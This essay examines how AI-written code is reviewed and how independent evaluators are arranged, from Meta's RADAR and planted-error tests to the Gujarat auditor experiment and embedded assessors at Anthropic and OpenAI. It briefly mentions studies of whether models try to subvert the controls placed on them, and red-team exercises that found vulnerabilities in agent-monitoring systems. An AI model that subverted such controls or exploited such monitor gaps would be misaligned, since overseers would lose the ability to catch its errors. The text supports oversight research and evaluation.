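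The practical disagreement is smaller than Monperrus's title suggests. He would still have people approve high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code, and changes that depend on requirements the agents can't see. The remaining dispute is whether routine changes also need human approval.

### Choosing what a person sees

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues that the amount of review should depend on a change's risk. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, takes a similar view in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). They ask what could go wrong with a change and whether a person or an automated check is better placed to catch it. Claude reviews and fixes most of their changes at least once before a person looks at them.

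Meta has tried a version of this on a large scale with a system called RADAR. It first applies rules about who or what wrote a code change. A statistical model then estimates the risk, and a language model reads the code. The language model can approve a change only if every part falls into a category that Meta considers safe, such as removing unused code, and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Changes to code that affects financial reporting always go to a person. An automated tool can make changes without human review only if its changes have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, and only up to a daily limit.

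By the time of the report, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put over 331,000 into use. Those changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often. But RADAR selects low-risk changes, so these figures don't show that it reviews code better than people do. Its risk score also misses some dangerous changes. It can be set to flag the riskiest 10% of changes, but it then catches only 60% of those that cause incidents. A company that uses such a score should also have people review a random sample of the changes rated low-risk, to estimate what the score misses.

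Which person reviews the code also matters. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that for 40.1% of agent-written changes on the code-sharing site GitHub, the only reviewer was the developer who had invoked the agent. The corresponding figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Developers who wrote the request know what they meant but may not notice that they left something out, so disputed cases should also go to another person.

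The share of agents' changes that entered projects without human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the share for human-written changes. At least in these public projects, developers were moving away from what Monperrus recommends.

The person who makes the final decision should look at the specification and the disputed code before seeing the AI reviewers' conclusions. Otherwise, that person may approve the change simply because the reviewers did. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for its review product, describes a related precaution. The product ranks its findings by severity but doesn't approve or block changes, so the team still decides.

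### What the extra steps cost

Extra reviewers can use far more computation than the original work. In Yang's experiment, a single model solved 78.8% of the problems when it could try again after an automatic checker rejected its answer. It used about 48,000 tokens per problem. Adding a planner and a separate reviewer raised the share solved to 85.2%, at 400,000 tokens per problem. The group discussion solved 89.2%, at 616,000 tokens per problem. Compared with the single model, both setups used about 5.5 million extra tokens for each additional problem solved. On the easiest problems, the extra agents added at most about 2 percentage points.

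This suggests running the full pipeline only on difficult or risky changes. A change to a button's colour may need only automatic tests, but an error in the returns policy could cost the shop money on every late delivery.

Human time may be the tighter limit. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that each engineer's code output had tripled in a year and that review had become a bottleneck, though the post also advertises a product meant to relieve it. AI reviewers relieve the bottleneck only if people can trust them enough to skip some of the reading, and for that a company needs to know how often the AI reviewers are wrong.

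### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

A company can measure a reviewer's accuracy by planting known errors in some code changes it believes are correct. It mixes these with untouched changes and sends them all through the normal review without marking them as tests. The reviewer's recall is the share of altered changes it catches, and its false rejection rate is the share of untouched changes it rejects. Someone must keep a list of the altered changes and make sure none of them is deployed.

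Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of a reviewer's recall. If a reviewer finds all five planted errors, as two models did in Calboreanu's test, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 48% to 100%. If it finds 60 out of 100, the interval runs from about 50% to 69%.

The planted errors should also resemble real ones. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, four models found 71% to 98% of the altered percentages but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts. A percentage that was off by several points often looked absurd, while a cost that was 13% too high could look reasonable. A company that planted only errors in percentages would overrate its reviewers. It can get more realistic errors by putting ones that reached users back into old versions of the code.

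The same test shows how much a second reviewer adds. Singh and Pawar published the number of errors that each pair of models missed. Qwen3.5, the strongest of the four, missed 45 of the 346 errors. The table shows how many of those 45 each of the other models also missed.

| Second reviewer | Errors missed alone | Missed by Qwen3.5 too | Expected if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 168 | 38 | 22 |
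| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 30 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84 | 25 | 11 |

All three would have helped, but a company that multiplied their separate miss rates would have expected at most about half as many errors to remain as actually did. DeepSeek would have been the best model to pair with Qwen because it caught 20 of the 45 errors Qwen missed. These counts leave out false alarms, so a company would also need to compare how many correct figures each model flagged.

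Planted errors can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. If a reviewer finds 30 of 50 planted errors and 12 real ones, its recall is 60%, which suggests there were about 20 real errors and about eight remain. But this assumes that the real errors were as easy to find as the planted ones. The small models in Tsui's study corrected planted mistakes far more often than their own, so more than eight probably remain.

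## Does it matter who employs the reviewer?

Planted errors show whether a reviewer notices a defect, but not whether the reviewer would report one that embarrassed whoever was paying for the review. A moderator from an unrelated project, or a model from another family, may notice things the author missed, but someone on the author's side may still be able to overrule the reviewer or cut off the reviewer's funding.

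### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying and validating systems, software and hardware, deals with these problems separately:

- Technical independence means that the reviewers did not develop the system and that they form their own understanding of the problem and the proposed solution.
- Managerial independence means that a separate organisation runs the review. It decides what to examine and how, and reports its findings without needing the developers' approval.
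- Financial independence means that the developers don't control the review's budget, so they can't stop an awkward analysis by moving the money elsewhere.

A review can have more of one kind of independence than another. In what the standard calls integrated review, reviewers work alongside the developers to give them quick feedback. This weakens their technical independence, but a separate organisation still manages and pays them. The standard's embedded review uses the developer's own staff and has little independence of any kind. AI companies now use "embedded" for outside evaluators who work on their premises, an arrangement closer to integrated review.

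NASA set up its Independent Verification and Validation programme in 1993, in response to recommendations that followed the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Its analysts don't work for the project whose software they examine, and they choose what to analyse based on risk. NASA's central safety office pays for the reviews it requires. A project manager can dispute a finding but can't end the review.

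The analysts and the project still belong to the same agency, so reviewers can be quite independent without having a different ultimate employer. But the analysts remain exposed to pressures on the whole agency, such as a launch date that everyone wants to keep. NASA reserves the programme mainly for its most important missions, so comparing those missions with others would not show how much the independence adds.

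### The auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on this question concerns factories. In Gujarat, a state in western India, plants with a high potential to pollute must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly moved 233 of 473 plants to a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

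- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were close to the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from a boiler's chimney. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it was not. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations across the pollutants measured, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

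Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. An auditor who can measure soot correctly at one plant can do so at the next. The false reports were therefore not blind spots like those Tsui found in language models, and a more careful reading would not have fixed them.

The experiment doesn't show which change produced the improvement, because random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements all began together. The bonus for accuracy came a year later, but by then the auditors had also had a year to get used to the system, so comparing the two years doesn't cleanly isolate the bonus's effect. The fixed fee was also set to cover the cost of a proper audit, which the plants' own payments often had not. We therefore can't conclude that changing who pays is enough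 to make auditors honest. The results do show that an outside auditor can be nearly useless when the company being audited picks and pays the auditor and nobody checks the work.

The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could close a plant. If nobody could have acted on the reports, the auditors might have become honest without the factories polluting less.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

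AI developers have started to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions of sensitive information but can't veto the team's reports, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

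METR had worked under weaker terms before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but did neither. When METR (2026) summarised its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could edit the draft before METR approved the final text.

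OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models.

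OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays before publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's more detailed terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

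OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models, and METR has found faults in two of them. The first, from February 2026, argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research and development. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also thought that the survey was too small to reveal much and that the report did not support its conclusion. It still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. An independent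 check inside the company could also have caught the miscount, which was a clerical error.

The fault in the August report is harder to classify. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

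METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration, and the wording had passed Anthropic's own review. But somebody at Anthropic had evidently seen the uncertainty, since it appeared in the private version. The public sentence was also literally consistent with 1.97. Whatever the reason, the company seems to have failed to tell readers something it knew. A reviewer inside the company would have needed both the skill to notice the wording and enough authority to get it changed.

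The consequences were fairly limited. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models available on 15 July were low. Unlike Anthropic, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could also have requested an external review of the August report. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not requested a review, so its right to do so added no outside check on the report.

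METR then made its own estimate, with much more access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work involved the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, eleven weeks on site and about fifteen staff interviews. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate doesn't by itself contradict the August wording, because it covers every cause of faster progress, and METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

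Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

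### Scoring the arrangements

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the definitions in IEEE 1012. The two systems from Gujarat are there for comparison.

| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | High | Low: the plant chose the auditor | Low: the plant paid |
| Gujarat, new system | High | High: random assignment | High: a central pool paid |
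| METR at Anthropic | High, though it relies on Anthropic's data | Medium: no veto, but Anthropic grants the access and can redact | High: donors pay, though Anthropic supplies free tokens |
| Accenture at Anthropic | High | Unsettled: no standards for access or reporting | Low: Anthropic pays |
| OpenAI's four assessors | High for METR, Apollo and Transluce, medium for Goodfire | Medium to low: agreed scope, redactions and delays | High for METR, the others not rated |

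METR is funded by donations. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. Its *Updates* page records about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it doesn't need a developer's money to survive. But it uses a lot of free tokens from the companies it studies and needs their permission for access. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful even if nobody is paying it.

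The financial rating for OpenAI covers only METR. If OpenAI paid any of the other three for its assessment, that would count against the assessor just as Anthropic's payments count against Accenture. Goodfire gets a lower technical rating because its work includes monitoring and debugging training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well be useful to OpenAI, but a reviewer that helps fix a system will later be judging partly its own work.

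Accenture, a consulting firm, has the weakest claim to financial independence. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. It acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, and that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better than paying the evaluator directly. Accenture's commercial interests don't show that its findings will be wrong, but the arrangement shares two features with Gujarat's old system: the company under review chooses the reviewer and pays it.

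None of these arrangements includes the random assignment or repeat measurements introduced in Gujarat. A developer could come closer by letting a second evaluator it did not choose redo a random sample of the first one's analyses using the unredacted evidence. This would help most where the public can't see the evidence, but nobody has tested it on AI evaluators.

### Access or distance

The case for working inside the company is that outsiders often can't see what matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outside tests have often covered only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Some of the worst problems could arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Apollo cites a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, an AI platform, which it says arose much earlier in development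 than such tests would reach. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs, and testing the model alone can't reveal these.

Access seems to help people find defects. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with a second person from Redwood Research, reviewers also found a number of vulnerabilities. Neither exercise had a comparison group of company employees with the same time and instructions to attack the systems, so the results could be due to the task as much as to who employed the reviewers.

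Gyges (2026) makes the opposite case in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers the question "No." METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't remove its supervisor.

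Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its criticism of the August report. That criticism is evidence against the idea that METR is too close to Anthropic to say anything unwelcome. It is weaker evidence about what METR would do if a finding threatened a major product launch or its own access. The objection about authority still stands, because METR can publish a conclusion but can't make Anthropic act on it.

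The standard's integrated form is a useful model because access and distance are partly separate problems. Evaluators can sit beside the developers while someone else pays their salaries, chooses their assignments and decides when they leave. Friendships may still form, and the evaluators will hear the developers' explanations before reaching a verdict, as a Fagan inspector hears the author's. Rotating the staff and having someone off site read the evidence first might reduce both effects, though this is conjecture.

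### Government evaluators

A government could provide the authority that METR lacks. Some bank regulators already combine that authority with pooled funding. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency funds itself with fees from the banks it supervises, but those banks don't choose its examiners.

In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. As of 4 December 2026 it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the publication Transformer. Two rival proposals for regulating the most advanced AI were not law either.

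Evaluators of this kind would have high managerial and financial independence, since the company could not dismiss them or stop their pay. Their technical independence would depend on whether the government could hire people who understand the systems well enough to form their own view. They would also bring the government's interests, for instance if it wanted to use the same models for defence.
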